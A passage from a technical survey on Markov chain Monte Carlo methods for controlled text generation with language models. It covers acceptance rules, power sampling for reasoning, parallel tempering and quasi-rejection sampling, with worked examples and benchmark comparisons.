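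The block sampler also drew more rewrites than the reranker on the Shakespeare data. It ran ten chains of 20 steps, or 200 rewrites per sentence, while the reranker drew 10. Its lead when rewriting into Shakespearean English may therefore come partly from having more attempts. On the formality data, both methods drew 100 rewrites, and the block sampler won clearly in one direction and tied in the other. This is better evidence that the chain helps. It probably helps because it can improve on a rewrite it has already accepted, whereas the reranker always starts from the source.

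Two details make the comparison less certain. The discriminator used to judge style was also part of the energy, so the evaluation favours any method that minimises that energy. It is also unclear whether the reranking score included a similarity measure, because Forristal and colleagues define the score as the full energy but later attribute the reranker's drift in meaning to the lack of such a measure.

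The block sampler also ends with a reranking step, which keeps the lowest-energy sentence among the final sentences of its ten chains. Even if every chain sampled the target distribution exactly, the kept sentence would not be a sample from it, because it would fall in the lowest-energy tenth of the distribution 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰) instead of 10%. Both methods in the comparison therefore search for a low-energy rewrite, and the results give little evidence about which would reproduce the target distribution better.

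### How far prompting alone now goes

Flan-T5 dates from 2022. Newer models follow instructions better, which raises the question of whether a plain request is now enough.

In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) compared prompting with several kinds of stepwise guidance, including FUDGE and DExperts. Crowd workers rated how favourable the continuations were on a scale from 1 to 10. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, a plain prompt scored 8.11 and FUDGE scored 7.49, while continuations written by one of the researchers scored 8.04. Prompting also did well on most other matters of style, but badly on exact structure. Only 12% of outputs had exactly five words when the prompt asked for five, and none had exactly two verbs. The study did not include samplers such as Mix and Match, and its models are now old.

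More recently, Liu and Koehn (2026), in *RT-SFT*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Shakespeare and GYAFC datasets, giving it five similar examples with each request. Their classifiers accepted 77% of the Shakespeare rewrites as Shakespearean and 52% of the GYAFC rewrites as formal. Fine-tuning the model raised these figures to as much as 84% and 64%. They are not comparable with the block sampler's 90% and 91%, which come from different classifiers that had also guided the sampler.

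Son, Eom and colleagues (2024) directly compared prompting to Mix and Match in *LaSEr-Edit*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find the offending passages in a text and then revise them.

| Task and method | Requirement met | Similarity to the source | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing toxicity, prompting | 100% | 0.78 | 12.35 |
| Removing toxicity, Mix and Match | 99% | 0.94 | 0.06 |
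| Removing contradictions, prompting | 92% | 0.90 | 7.67 |
| Removing contradictions, Mix and Match | 97% | 0.85 | 0.21 |

Mix and Match controlled the text about as well as prompting or better, and it preserved much more of the toxic texts' original wording. But it was about 200 times slower on that task. Son and colleagues left Mix and Match out of a third task, which required whole sets of statements to be consistent, after estimating that it would take 54.5 days on one graphics card.

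Prompting did worse when a text had to meet two requirements at once. When Son and colleagues asked Qwen to make texts both non-toxic and consistent, a plain request succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 87% for their own editor. The editor uses energies to find the bad passages, takes replacement words from a masked language model, and searches for the combination with the lowest energy. An energy can therefore still improve on prompting, though here a search was enough and no Markov chain was needed.

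All these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Today's largest models are much more capable, so the results probably understate how well prompting alone can work. But prompting alone gives no control over the distribution of outputs, which is the reason for adding an acceptance test.

### The problem of the reverse probability

The acceptance test uses the probability of the reverse rewrite, which an effective prompt makes very small. Suppose Flan-T5, asked for Shakespearean English, turns "How are you?" into "How art thou?" with probability 0.3. Given "How art thou?" and the same instruction, it might return "How are you?" with probability 0.0001. The ratio is 1 to 3,000, so the chain is certain to accept the rewrite only if it lowers the energy by at least about 8.

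A large weight on the discriminator can outweigh this penalty. Forristal and colleagues set this weight to 20 by hand for most of their tasks. At that weight, raising the probability of the wanted style from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the energy by 44. The differences in energy are smaller among sentences that already have the wanted style, so the reverse probability can determine whether the chain moves.

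In their experiments, Forristal and colleagues replaced q(x | x′) with q(x | x), the probability that Flan-T5 returns the current sentence unchanged. Flan-T5 often did so, which wasted steps. The replacement makes the chain more likely to accept a real change when Flan-T5 was likely to copy the sentence. If the probability of copying "How are you?" is 0.5, the ratio in the example becomes 0.5/0.3, and the chain accepts "How art thou?" even if the energy rises by 0.5.

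With this change, the chain's long-run distribution is no longer guaranteed to be the target. If the two sentences had equal energy, a chain that sampled from the target would visit them equally often. With the replacement, a chain that moved only between these two would leave the modern sentence on 30% of steps and the Shakespearean one on 0.01%, so it would spend 3,000 times as long on the Shakespearean one. Someone who wants Shakespearean English may welcome this error, but it makes the output depend on the prompt as well as on the energy. Forristal and colleagues acknowledge that the theory no longer applies and report that the approximation worked well in practice.

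The program can avoid copies and keep the sampling exact by discarding them and drawing again, which divides the probability of every other rewrite of x by 1 − q(x | x). Flan-T5 can supply all the probabilities needed to correct the acceptance rule. Redrawing would stop the chain from wasting steps on copies, but it would not make the reverse rewrites any more likely.

#### Samplers that drop the reverse term

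Many later samplers cannot compute the reverse probability because they use models through online services that do not reveal token probabilities. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *SMCEvolve*, apply prompted rewrites to computer programs. Their target is m(x) × exp(βR(x)), where m is the language model's own distribution, R is a reward for how well the program performs, and β sets the strength of the reward. The correct acceptance ratio is

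exp( β(R(x′) − R(x)) ) × [ m(x′) q(x | x′) ] / [ m(x) q(x′ | x) ]

They keep only the first factor, arguing that most edits are small and so the remaining factor should be close to 1. They cite high acceptance rates as indirect support, but this support is weak because the simplified rule omits the remaining factor. A high acceptance rate under that rule shows only that the reward seldom falls by much. The argument about small edits also doesn't apply to two of their four types of proposal, which rewrite the program from scratch.

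Zhang, Lian and Li (2026) make the same simplification in *Verbalized Particle Posterior* when they sample hypotheses written in ordinary language, and they say that it breaks detailed balance. The accept-or-reject step was still useful. In one task, a model had to discover from examples that a label depends on whether the sum of a number's digits is even. Accepting every proposal reduced accuracy by 22.2 percentage points, because one bad revision could then replace a good hypothesis.

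The same conflict between useful proposals and correct sampling appears in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024), which uses a language model to propose concepts for a classifier. If the prompt contains no data, most proposals are irrelevant and the chain rejects them. Including all the data improves the proposals, but accepting them all as if they were exact samples may lead to an invalid distribution.

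*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* avoids the reverse term by using a symmetric proposal, which draws each new value uniformly from the permitted ones, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 30 for a cat's age. The language model then chooses between the old value x and the new value x′. Detailed balance holds if it picks x′ with probability p(x′) / (p(x) + p(x′)), which is known as Barker's rule and is an alternative to the Metropolis-Hastings formula. But a model's choices need not follow this rule. With the decision framed as a bet, an 8-billion-parameter model seemed to accept at random. The approach also doesn't extend to whole sentences, because a sentence drawn uniformly from all possible strings would be gibberish.

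#### When dropping it is harmless

The factor that Jiang and colleagues leave out is exactly 1 if

m(x) q(x′ | x) = m(x′) q(x | x′)

This is detailed balance for the rewriting process itself, with the frozen model's distribution as the target. Asking for reversible edits does not ensure it, as *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) points out about its own prompted rewrites of training problems. The request makes the reverse edit possible without making it equally likely.

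Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, measured forward and reverse probabilities directly. They gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A as 1 and Z as 26) and asked for another such word. If this process satisfies detailed balance for some distribution, the product of the probabilities around any loop of three words must be the same in both directions. For GPT-5 Nano, the two products agreed within measurement error across 140 loops. In a second experiment, several models rewrote mathematical formulas, and the log-ratios of forward to reverse probabilities correlated at 0.92 with differences in a score fitted to each formula.

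Forward and reverse rewrites can still have very different probabilities. The scores of five example formulas run from −3.3 to 5.7, which implies that a move between the two extremes is about 8,000 times as likely in one direction as in the other. If these results also hold for prompted rewriting of text, a chain without the reverse term still has a definite target, which is the distribution that the rewriter would settle into by itself, multiplied by exp(βR(x)). That distribution depends on the prompt, and nobody knows it in advance. The loop test requires moves in both directions to be common enough to count, so it leaves out strongly one-way rewrites like the Shakespearean one.

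The other two models in the word experiment show a different risk, repetition. In 20,000 attempts each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 different valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 13, with Gemini ending up alternating between "attitude" and "discipline". A chain with such a proposal mixes badly whatever its acceptance rule, because new candidates are so rare.

A frozen model can satisfy the condition almost exactly by regenerating part of its own text instead of following an instruction to rewrite. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) keeps the beginning of the current text and has the model write a new ending, so the acceptance rule needs only a simple correction for length. The paper notes that the rule is no longer this simple when a different model makes the proposals.

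## Regenerating the ending, and whether the chain converges

To regenerate an ending, a program cuts the current text at a random point and lets the frozen model continue from there. The new ending is usually fluent, and it can be longer or shorter than the old one.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that physicists developed the same move, called transition path sampling, to study the trajectories of physical systems. The paper cites two earlier uses with language models. QUEST (2024) samples translations, using an estimate of translation quality as the energy. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) introduced QAlign, whose energy comes from a reward model.

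### The acceptance rule

Suppose the target is the frozen model's distribution multiplied by exp(−E):

p(x) ∝ m(x) × exp(−E(x))

Write |x| for the number of tokens in x, counting the end-of-text token. The program picks one of these tokens at random, keeps the tokens before it, which form the beginning u, and draws the rest from the model. The model continues u into the text y with probability m(y)/m(u), so the probability of proposing y with this cut is

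(1/|x|) × m(y)/m(u)

The reverse move cuts y at the same point and has probability (1/|y|) × m(x)/m(u). In the Metropolis-Hastings ratio, the model's probabilities cancel:

[ m(y) exp(−E(y)) × m(x)/|y| ] / [ m(x) exp(−E(x)) × m(y)/|x| ] = exp(E(x) − E(y)) × |x|/|y|

Two texts can share several possible cuts, but the rule balances the flow through each cut separately, so it also balances the total.

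The factor |x|/|y| corrects for the choice of cut. Each position is half as likely to be the cut in a text twice as long, so the chain is less likely to reverse a move to a longer text. Without this factor, a 200-token answer would appear twice as often as it should relative to a 100-token one.

The three film sentences from the toy example each have six tokens, so the factor is 1 and acceptance depends only on the classifier's scores. From sentence A, "The film lasts two hours", the model regenerates the third word if the cut falls at one of the first three tokens, which happens half the time. It then writes sentence C, "The film is a marvel", with probability 0.1, and the chain always accepts. In the other direction, the program proposes A with probability 0.5 × 0.6, and the chain accepts with probability 0.5/0.95. The flows in the two directions match, since 0.472 × 0.05 and 0.150 × 0.3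 × 0.53 are both about 0.024. The chain never has to pass through a garbled sentence, but a cut at the fourth token or later always leaves "The film lasts" in place.

The acceptance rule doesn't use the model's token probabilities. As Dorman and colleagues note, the method therefore needs only the model's output, so it can work through an online service that can continue a given beginning.

The model writes each new ending without using the energy, which affects only whether the chain accepts it. A late cut changes little of the text, while an early cut can change all of it, but longer endings are usually less likely to be accepted. This tradeoff is why such chains progress slowly on mathematics problems, according to He and colleagues.

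### Endings that must follow a grammar

If the model rarely satisfies a constraint, as with the SQLite test files, nearly every new ending is useless. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' sampler therefore generates each new ending under a grammar mask and uses the acceptance rule to remove the distortion that masking causes.

Masking divides each token's probability by the total probability of the tokens that the grammar allows at that step. Let M(x) be the product of these totals over the regenerated part of x. For uniformly chosen cuts, the acceptance ratio becomes

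M(y)/M(x) × |x|/|y|

The chain thus favours endings from which the mask removed little of the model's probability.

In the earlier example, the model starts 90% of its texts with "a" and the rest with "b". Only 1% of the endings it writes after "a" are valid, but all of those after "b" are. If the program regenerates the whole text at every step, the length factor no longer applies. When the current text begins with "a", the program proposes one that begins with "b" 10% of the time, and the chain always accepts it. When the current text begins with "b", the program proposes one that begins with "a" 90% of the time, but the chain accepts only one in 100 of these proposals. In the long run, 8% of texts begin with "a", which is the correct share. If the chain starts from a masked sample, this share falls from 90% to 34% after 10 steps and to less than 9% after 50.

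Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the cut. Uniform cuts are equally likely at every position, priority cuts fall more often where the model was uncertain about the next token, and restarts regenerate everything. They tested the three methods with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 36 tasks that involved writing formulas, loop invariants for programs, or parse trees of English sentences. After ten steps, divergence from the target was lower than with plain masking by an average factor of 2.1 for uniform cuts, 2.4 for priority cuts and 5.1 for restarts. These factors come from a measure that differs from the true divergence by an unknown constant, so they are better for ranking the methods than for judging how close each came to the target.

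Restarts did best even though they don't use the current text. So for short outputs with a good proposal, drawing new texts and correcting their frequencies can work better than revising one text.

The samplers were also useful for fuzzing, a way of finding bugs by running a program on many altered versions of some starting inputs. For each method, a fuzzer ran for an hour, starting from 100 SQLite test files the method had produced. It reached 33.7% of the branches in SQLite's code when the files came from ten steps of the chain with priority cuts, compared with 29.9% for ASAp and 28.3% for masking. With only two steps, the chain did about as well as masking.

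Getting closer to the target helped overall, but among the three kinds of cut, the closer a sampler came to the target, the lower its coverage, although the differences were small. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that priority cuts produce more variants of the same file, which may be what a fuzzer needs.

### Power sampling

The best-known test of this proposal uses a target with no discriminator at all. The power distribution raises the model's probability for each whole text to a power α above 1 and renormalises:

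p(x) ∝ m(x)^α

Karan and Du proposed sampling from it in 2025 as a way to improve reasoning without training. They assume that the answers a model considers more probable are also more likely to be correct, so making probable answers more frequent should raise accuracy. The experiments below mostly use α = 4, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

This differs from the common practice of sampling at low temperature, which raises each next-token probability to a power separately. Suppose a model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time, and that "a" has three equally likely endings while "b" has only one. The text that begins with "b" has probability 0.4, and each text that begins with "a" has probability 0.2. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling starts with "a" 84% of the time because it uses only the first token's probabilities to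 choose that token, whereas the power distribution starts with "b" 84% of the time because "b" leads to the most probable text.

Karan and Du's sampler builds the answer in blocks:

1. Write the next 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. Pick a cut at random anywhere in the answer so far, and regenerate everything after it, again at low temperature.
3. Accept or reject the new version by the Metropolis-Hastings rule, with the power distribution for texts of the current length as the target.
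4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1, until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The acceptance ratio again simplifies. At each position, low-temperature sampling raises the next-token probabilities to the power α and divides them by their sum. If S(x) is the product of these sums over the regenerated part of x, the ratio for a move from x to y is S(y)/S(x). With α = 4, the sum is 1 where the model is certain of the next token and 1/27 where it splits its probability equally among three tokens. The chain therefore moves towards answers in which the model was more certain along the way.

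*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists Karan and Du's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
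| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and science, and did better on programming, which the reinforcement learning did not target. But lowering the temperature alone gave about three quarters of power sampling's improvement over ordinary sampling on each test, with almost no extra computation. Power sampling generates about 40 times as many tokens as a single full-length answer contains, according to the formula that Guo and colleagues derive.

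### Reaching the early decisions

A few early choices in a model's reasoning can determine everything that follows. A proof by induction and a proof by contradiction may both be probable, but the Markov chain can move from one to the other only by cutting near the point where the model chose the method. In a full-length answer, an average of only three or four of Karan and Du's 160 uniformly random cuts fall within the first 20 tokens.

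Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, place the cuts where the model seems to face a decision. They favour positions where the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when several tokens are plausible, has just jumped. The jump matters more than the level because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision. The probability of cutting at a position is proportional to the fourth power of the jump in entropy there.

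Because these chances depend on the text, the acceptance ratio needs another factor. The jump at the cut depends only on the opening shared by the old and new texts, so it cancels. The factor is therefore the sum of the jumps in the old text, each raised to the power, divided by the same sum for the new text. It replaces the |x|/|y| used for uniform cuts. The target stays the same, and the program already has the entropies from scoring the text.

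To check whether jumps mark real decisions, Zhou and colleagues regenerated the endings of MATH500 answers, drawing 16 endings from each of a set of positions with very large or very small jumps. The number of distinct final answers averaged 63% of the number of endings after large jumps and 47% after small ones. Answers therefore tended to diverge more after large jumps, but they often differed after small jumps too.

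A theorem also bounds the number of steps needed for mixing in a simplified model, where reasoning forms a tree with k decisions on every path and all complete paths are about equally probable. With entropy-based cuts, the number of steps grows in proportion to k. With uniform cuts, it grows at least in proportion to the length of the text divided by the position of the first decision. This explains why the method could help, but the theorem assumes that entropy jumps occur exactly at the decisions.

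The new cuts gave higher accuracy than uniform cuts in every combination of five models and four benchmarks, though often by a point or less. The largest gain was on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 73.1% to 79.0%. A sequential Monte Carlo sampler for the same target reached 78.9%.

#### Saving computation

Guo and colleagues also use entropy, mainly to save time. Their method, EGPS, skips the Metropolis-Hastings steps in any block where entropy stayed low throughout. In the other blocks, it cuts shortly before high-entropy tokens and draws five candidate endings at once. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was up to 12.6 times faster than uniform cuts, with equal or better accuracy. The reported accuracies use the best of several entropy thresholds for each benchmark. In repeat experiments with eight random seeds, EGPS was still more accurate than uniform cuts on MATH500 and about as accurate on the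 other two benchmarks.

EGPS leaves out the factor for the choice of cut, so its long-run distribution is not exactly the power distribution. Guo and colleagues found that restoring the factor usually changed the acceptance ratio very little. They also compared the likelihoods of EGPS's answers with those from Karan and Du's sampler. There was no detectable difference when EGPS could revise only the current block, but its likelihoods were higher when it could revise the whole answer. The restricted version therefore agrees with the older sampler after the same small number of steps per block, but this does not show that either has reached the power distribution.

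#### Several chains at once

A lower power flattens the distribution, which lets a chain move more freely between lines of reasoning. Parallel tempering, an older technique from physics, runs several chains at different powers and lets them exchange texts. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, apply it to power sampling. If a chain with power α₁ holds text x₁ and one with a higher power α₂ holds x₂, they swap with probability

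min( 1, [ m(x₁)/m(x₂) ]^(α₂ − α₁) )

The swap always happens if the flatter chain has found the more probable text. With powers of 2 and 4, it happens a quarter of the time if the flatter chain's text is half as probable as the other chain's. The program already has both probabilities, so a swap takes almost no computation.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues also found an error in earlier code for power sampling. When an answer had ended early, the program regenerated it only up to its current length, so the chain could move to a shorter answer but never back to a longer one. In a two-token example, the error leaves the sampler permanently 0.5 away from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their version can always regenerate up to the full length allowed at that stage.

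With Qwen3-8B, parallel tempering reached 88.0% on MATH500, while a single chain that generated the same number of tokens reached 85.6%. Running the same number of chains without swaps and choosing the most probable result gave 86.0%. On 60 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, the chains scored 78.3% with swaps and 76.7% without, a difference of one problem. Swapping helped in every comparison, but some gains are too small to be reliable on their own. Updating four chains together on the same hardware took only 3% longer than updating one, but used 3.7 times as much memory for stored intermediate results.

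He and colleagues use another form of replica exchange, a family of methods in which chains swap states. Their chains all have the same power but hold texts of different lengths, from one block up to the complete answer. In a swap, the program removes the last block from the longer text, writes a new block at the end of the shorter one, and accepts or rejects both changes together. A good beginning can then pass from chains with shorter texts to chains with longer ones, block by block, so the program doesn't need to regenerate a long ending in one step.

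Replica exchange improved faster with extra computation than Karan and Du's chain did. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it reached 74.6%, compared with 68.5% for low-temperature sampling and 77.0% for a sequential Monte Carlo sampler with a comparable budget. Best-of-N, which had already beaten the original chain, also beat replica exchange and roughly matched sequential Monte Carlo. Replica exchange had the advantage when it could return several answers, because its answers were more varied and more often included a correct one.

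### Sampling or hill climbing

Best-of-N performs well, so these methods may work because they find probable answers, whether or not they sample from the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that this happens with realistic amounts of computation.

Talwar and colleagues ran a Metropolis-Hastings chain for 400 steps and compared it with a hill climber, which ignores the proposal probabilities and judges new text only by its likelihood. As α increased, the chain behaved more like the hill climber and tended to stay at one highly probable answer. They explain that the target's part of the acceptance ratio gains influence as α grows. This explanation calls for caution because in Karan and Du's sampler the α-th powers in the target and the proposal cancel exactly, leaving S(y)/S(x). A chain that had converged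 to a very concentrated target would also stay among the most probable answers, so a lack of movement does not prove that the chain failed to converge.

The evidence is clearer for Power-SMC, a sequential Monte Carlo sampler for the power distribution. Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 partial answers and measured the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative as the weighted set. It fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens after each resampling. By the end, all 64 answers descended from six beginnings. The answers' likelihoods hardly changed between α = 1.5 and α = 4, although the target distributions are very different.

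A related method estimates each candidate's future score by sampling trial continuations from the model and averaging their probabilities, each raised to the power α. Talwar and colleagues point out that the most probable continuation usually dominates this average, so for almost any α above 1 the method picks the candidate with the most probable single continuation.

They also tested whether selection alone could replace the weights. One baseline was best-of-N at low temperature, choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. Another wrote 16 answers in parallel and, after every 64 tokens, replaced all but the four most probable with copies of those four. As an alternative to sampling, they fine-tuned a model to match the power distribution directly, which avoids the problem of mixing but means the model is no longer frozen. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

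| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Best-of-N | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N with copying | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned to match the target | none | 78.4% | 43.6% |

Best-of-N with copying recovered at least four fifths of Power-SMC's gain over low temperature on every model. On GPQA Diamond, however, best-of-N with copying did worse than low temperature, while ordinary best-of-N did slightly better than Power-SMC. The comparison doesn't include a Metropolis-Hastings chain, so it is better evidence about Power-SMC than about regenerating endings.

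Results from the fine-tuned models are mixed on whether the power distribution is a good target. Matching it more closely gave the best results of any method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including 41.0% on GPQA Diamond, where no other method exceeded 36.5%. On Phi-3.5-mini it did worse than Power-SMC in mathematics, and on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B the training failed because the answers became too short. Talwar and colleagues conclude that sharpening helps only when the model is already reasonably good at the task.

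#### Harder problems

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling with Karan and Du's settings but a longer limit of 8,192 tokens. On MATH500, power sampling raised three models' scores by 2.35 to 3.50 percentage points over ordinary sampling. But with eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. Power sampling mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

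There was no consistent gain on AIME. The table compares power sampling with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning.

| Model and contest | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
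| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Each contest has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points between the first three methods mean little. The gap between these methods and reinforcement learning is more consistent. Language models tend to give repetitive text high probability. Under power sampling, the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share that never reached a final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

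Zhang and colleagues also had the base model write answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. They differed at about 4% of positions, and the substitutions recovered 90% of the improvement from reinforcement learning on AIME. The training had therefore changed some choices in ways that sharpening the base model's own preferences did not reproduce.

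These findings seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, whose chains improved every model on AIME 2026. Different baselines explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues compared their chains with sampling at temperature 1, where Qwen3-8B-Base solved 3.2% of the problems. It solved 6.4% with low-temperature sampling, 9.5% with chains that used uniform cuts and 10.3% with chains that used entropy-based cuts. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used temperature 0.6, which leaves less room for improvement.

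#### What the defenders can show

Several of the comparisons above favor the chain over simple selection. Zhou and colleagues gave best-of-N at least as many tokens as their sampler used, including those in the endings it rejected. The chain with entropy-based cuts scored higher than best-of-N from ordinary samples in all six tests, and higher than best-of-N from low-temperature samples in five of six. Theodoropoulos and colleagues found that chains that exchange texts beat the same number of separate chains. Best-of-N also returns a single answer, while a sampler can supply a varied set, as He and colleagues note.

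These results show that a well-designed chain can find good answers more efficiently than independent attempts. They don't show whether the chain samples from the power distribution, because a better hill climber would produce the same improvement. Zhou and colleagues report that their sampler reaches answers of higher likelihood than uniform cuts do, which fits either explanation. The distinction may not matter to someone who wants one correct answer, but it matters for fuzzing, for estimating how often a model produces a certain kind of text, and for any other use that depends on output frequencies.

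All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used 7 to 9 billion. They don't show how much a far stronger model would gain.

### Measuring the distance from the target

Dorman and colleagues needed correct frequencies because they wanted to estimate the probability of very unusual texts. They asked how often an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. Their energy was a readability score multiplied by a weight, which they increased in ten stages so the chain moved gradually from ordinary stories to rare ones. They could then combine the samples from all stages to recover the original probabilities, including some far too small to estimate from millions of ordinary samples.

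For texts of only 100 tokens, they ran each stage for 40,000 steps, whereas Karan and Du's sampler takes 160 steps for a full-length answer of 3,072 tokens. They discarded the first tenth of each stage and applied the Gelman-Rubin test, which checks whether separate chains give similar results. They excluded the stages that still failed. Doubling the number of steps also changed some of the smallest probability estimates by nearly 100%.

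The readability score also had to be limited, because very rare texts could combine an extreme score with a high probability under the model, and a chain that reached one would reject almost every other proposed text. Many of the hardest-to-read texts were long repetitions, such as a character's name that continued as "rururu" for dozens of tokens.

Agreement between chains is useful evidence, but all of them may have missed the same region. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, warn about this and propose a sampler whose distance from the target can be estimated. Their method, quasi-rejection sampling, uses a fixed proposal distribution q that produces complete texts independently, such as a prompted or fine-tuned language model. Let P(x) be the target probability before normalisation. The program draws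 x from q and keeps it with probability

min( 1, P(x) / (βq(x)) )

The user chooses the number β. If P(x)/q(x) never exceeds β, this is ordinary rejection sampling and the output follows the target exactly. Otherwise, texts with a ratio above β appear less often than they should. Eikema and colleagues prove that the output's distance from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most the total target probability of those texts. A larger β brings the output closer to the target but makes the program reject more texts.

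For the three film sentences, let q be the language model, so that P(x)/q(x) is the classifier's score. With β = 1, the output is exact and the program keeps 64% of its draws. With β = 0.8, it keeps 78%. Only sentence C scores above 0.8, so its share of the output falls from 15% to 13%. The output's distance from the target is then 0.02, well below the guaranteed limit of 0.15.

With real texts, the program can estimate the distance, the limit and the acceptance rate from one set of draws by weighting each draw x by P(x)/q(x). The user can then choose β knowing roughly how much accuracy they will lose for each gain in speed. No such estimate is available for a Metropolis-Hastings chain, because the probability of its current text after a given number of steps is generally unknown.

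Eikema and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as producing paraphrases and making GPT-2 write texts that contain the word "Wikileaks". At similar speed, chains that made local edits did much worse on fluency, diversity and meeting the constraints than methods that drew whole texts from a good proposal. Later work similarly found that full restarts came closest to the target when texts had to follow a grammar. In both cases, the advantage depends on a proposal that already produces suitable texts fairly often.

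Long reasoning is much harder for this approach. When q is low-temperature sampling and the target is the power distribution, P(x)/q(x) equals S(x), now taken over the whole text. S(x) is never above 1, so exact rejection sampling is possible in principle. But the program keeps each answer with probability S(x), which is around 10⁻³⁰ if the sum at each of 100 uncertain positions is about 0.5. With a small enough β, the program would accept most answers, but its output would stay close to low-temperature sampling. This would show up in the estimated distance only if the draws included some of the answers the power distribution favours.

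## Changing the length of the text

Moves that rewrite a whole text or regenerate its ending can change its length. Mix and Match keeps the length fixed because each of its moves replaces one token with another, so a chain that starts from a 12-token text produces only 12-token texts.

The chain is therefore ergodic only among texts of the same length. Let Zₙ be the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all texts of n tokens. In the long run, the chain visits each n-token text x with probability exp(−E(x))/Zₙ, which is the target distribution conditioned on that length. The full target also gives each length a total probability, Zₙ/Z, but a fixed-length chain provides no information about it. If we ran separate chains at 10, 12 and 14 tokens, we would not know how often to use the output of each.

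Forristal and colleagues tested their block sampler on Shakespearean lines, including "My wits faints." The modern human version, "I'm losing this duel of wits", has twice as many words. Mix and Match returned "my stomach flips", and it could not have produced the human version however long it ran, because it cannot change the length of the text. The block sampler produced "I feel like my wits are fading off into the sunset".

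### Inserting and deleting single words

Forristal and colleagues write that past work required a length fixed in advance. This is true of Mix and Match, but not of every sampler that makes small edits. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *CGMH*, had already added insertions and deletions. Their target is a language model's probability multiplied by scores for the constraints, such as 1 if a sentence contains all the required keywords and 0 otherwise. At each step, the program picks a word at random and makes one of three moves with equal probability:

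- Replace the word with one drawn from the target's own probabilities for that position. To save time, the program considers only a shortlist of words that fit both the text before and the text after.
- Insert a placeholder at that position and fill it in the same way.
- Delete the word.

A replacement is a Gibbs step, so the chain always accepts it. For an insertion that turns x into x′, let g(w) be the probability of drawing the inserted word w. The deletion that undoes it involves no draw, so the acceptance ratios are

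insertion, x to x′: p(x′) / [ p(x) g(w) ]

deletion, x′ to x: p(x) g(w) / p(x′)

Suppose the program inserts "well" into "The film is worth seeing". If the longer sentence is 0.02 times as probable as the original, and the program draws "well" with probability 0.25, it accepts the insertion with probability 0.02/0.25 = 0.08. It always accepts the reverse move, deleting "well".

These ratios omit the probability of choosing a position. In a sentence of n words, the program picks the place for an insertion with probability 1/n. The reverse deletion starts from n + 1 words, so the program picks the word to delete with probability 1/(n + 1). The exact insertion ratio therefore has an extra factor of n/(n + 1). Omitting it multiplies each sentence's long-run probability by its length, so a 20-word sentence appears twice as often as it should relative to a 10-word one.

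In one run, the chain turned "what movie do you like most" into "which movie do you think is the best" in six moves. It replaced "what" with "which", deleted "most", inserted "best", replaced "like" with "think", and inserted "the" and then "is". Before the last move, the sentence was the clumsy "which movie do you think the best".

Miao and colleagues tested the sampler with small language models on three tasks:

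- **Writing a sentence around one to four keywords.** Three volunteers rated fluency from 0 to 1. CGMH averaged between 0.45 and 0.65, depending on the number of keywords, and beat grid beam search, a left-to-right search that forces the keywords in, every time (0.32 to 0.55).
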